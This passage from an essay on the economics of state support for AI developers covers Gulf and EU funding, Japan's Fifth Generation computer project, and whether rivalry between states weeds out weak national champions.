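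Abu Dhabi is also a customer. Its government and national oil company agreed to use OpenAI's models while OpenAI was looking for capital in the region, according to Mint's *OpenAI's next big moves?*. This looks like an investor trying to secure access to a technology. Abu Dhabi's voters and workers do not depend on OpenAI, and MGX can move its money to Anthropic. A Gulf fund may be patient because it has oil money, but it lacks most of the reasons a home government has to support a firm. Qatar's state fund led a $250 million investment in the London start-up Builder.ai in 2023, and the company became insolvent two years later.

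European governments have spent less on AI developers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, but much of the total was to come from private investors. France's public investment bank owns a small part of the developer Mistral. German politicians had hoped that Aleph Alpha would become a national champion, but in 2024 it stopped competing to build the largest models, and no government paid for it to continue.

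European Union law also limits repeated rescues. A firm that has received state aid for rescue or restructuring normally cannot receive more such aid for ten years. The European Commission enforces this rule, and its officials do not lose votes when a factory closes. The rule is therefore more credible than a national government's own promise not to rescue a firm, although the Commission relaxed its state-aid rules during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

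The failures in all these regions involved chip makers or minor developers. No state has yet had to decide whether to close an AI company it considers essential.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's government ran an AI project largely outside the market. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 with a ten-year plan. At a central institute, researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other electronics companies worked on computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The government spent more than ¥50 billion on the project.

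The researchers built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. The project had committed early to logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for answers. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became so fast that the special machines lost much of their advantage. A company that relied on selling them would probably have had to change course or close, but the institute had no customers to lose, so it kept to its plan. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, and after a short follow-on project the institute closed.

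State backing thus protected the project from the market, but only for a decade. The project had an end date, and its researchers could return to their companies, which had kept selling conventional computers, so nobody's livelihood depended on it. A state-backed AI company with its own staff, shareholders and data centres would be harder to shut down.

Other governments reacted to Japan by starting projects of their own. In 1983, Britain launched the Alvey programme and the American military launched its Strategic Computing Initiative. Most of these projects also fell short of their largest ambitions. In this case, rivalry between states led more of them to spend money before it exposed the mistake.

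### Whether rivalry between states restores selection

A state can keep its AI companies going even if they lose customers, but it competes with other states. Hendrycks and Kulveit both expect countries that hold back on AI to lose ground to those that do not. On this view, a country whose protected companies fall behind will lose wealth or wars, so selection still happens between countries.

States seldom disappear, however. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died. That is about a third in 184 years, while a third of American concrete plants disappeared every five years. Most of the 66 were conquered, and conquest became very rare after 1945.

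Countries can also grow or shrink relative to one another without collapsing, but this is slow too. If better AI made one economy grow by one percentage point a year more than another, the ratio of their sizes would take about 70 years to double. A much larger advantage is possible, and Hendrycks might expect one, but then the outcome would depend on a single contest between two or three countries. With so few competitors, luck can decide who wins. And if the United States and China each back a similar mix of good and bad companies, competition between the two countries does little to favour the good ones.

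Imitation works faster, because a government that sees a foreign model outperform its own champion can withdraw support from the champion and back another company long before the country suffers serious harm. The comparison is fairly easy because public tests rank American and Chinese models side by side. If a country's citizens may use the foreign model, competition can push domestic companies to improve, as foreign ore pushed the Minnesota mines. Governments often remove that pressure on security grounds. China blocks the leading American chatbots, and several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in 2025.

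Security is also hard to judge. A café's customers decide every day whether its coffee is worth the price, but a military AI system may not face a real opponent for decades. Until then, officials have to rely on tests, demonstrations and their trust in the people who run the company. This may favor loyal executives over candid ones, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department suggests.

Rivalry between states can also soften companies' budget constraints, because it gives governments a reason to rescue them. Trump argued that Nvidia needed Huang to keep America's lead over China, and a president who believes the lead depends on a chief executive will probably believe the same of a failing AI developer. The stronger the rival state, the riskier it seems to let a national champion close.

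State backing can still put heavy pressure on companies to build more capable models, since that is what their sponsors want. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused and said, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company that depended on such a sponsor might not have to worry about its costs, but it would find it harder to halt training for safety reasons. OpenAI halted training for that reason that month, using its own investors' money.
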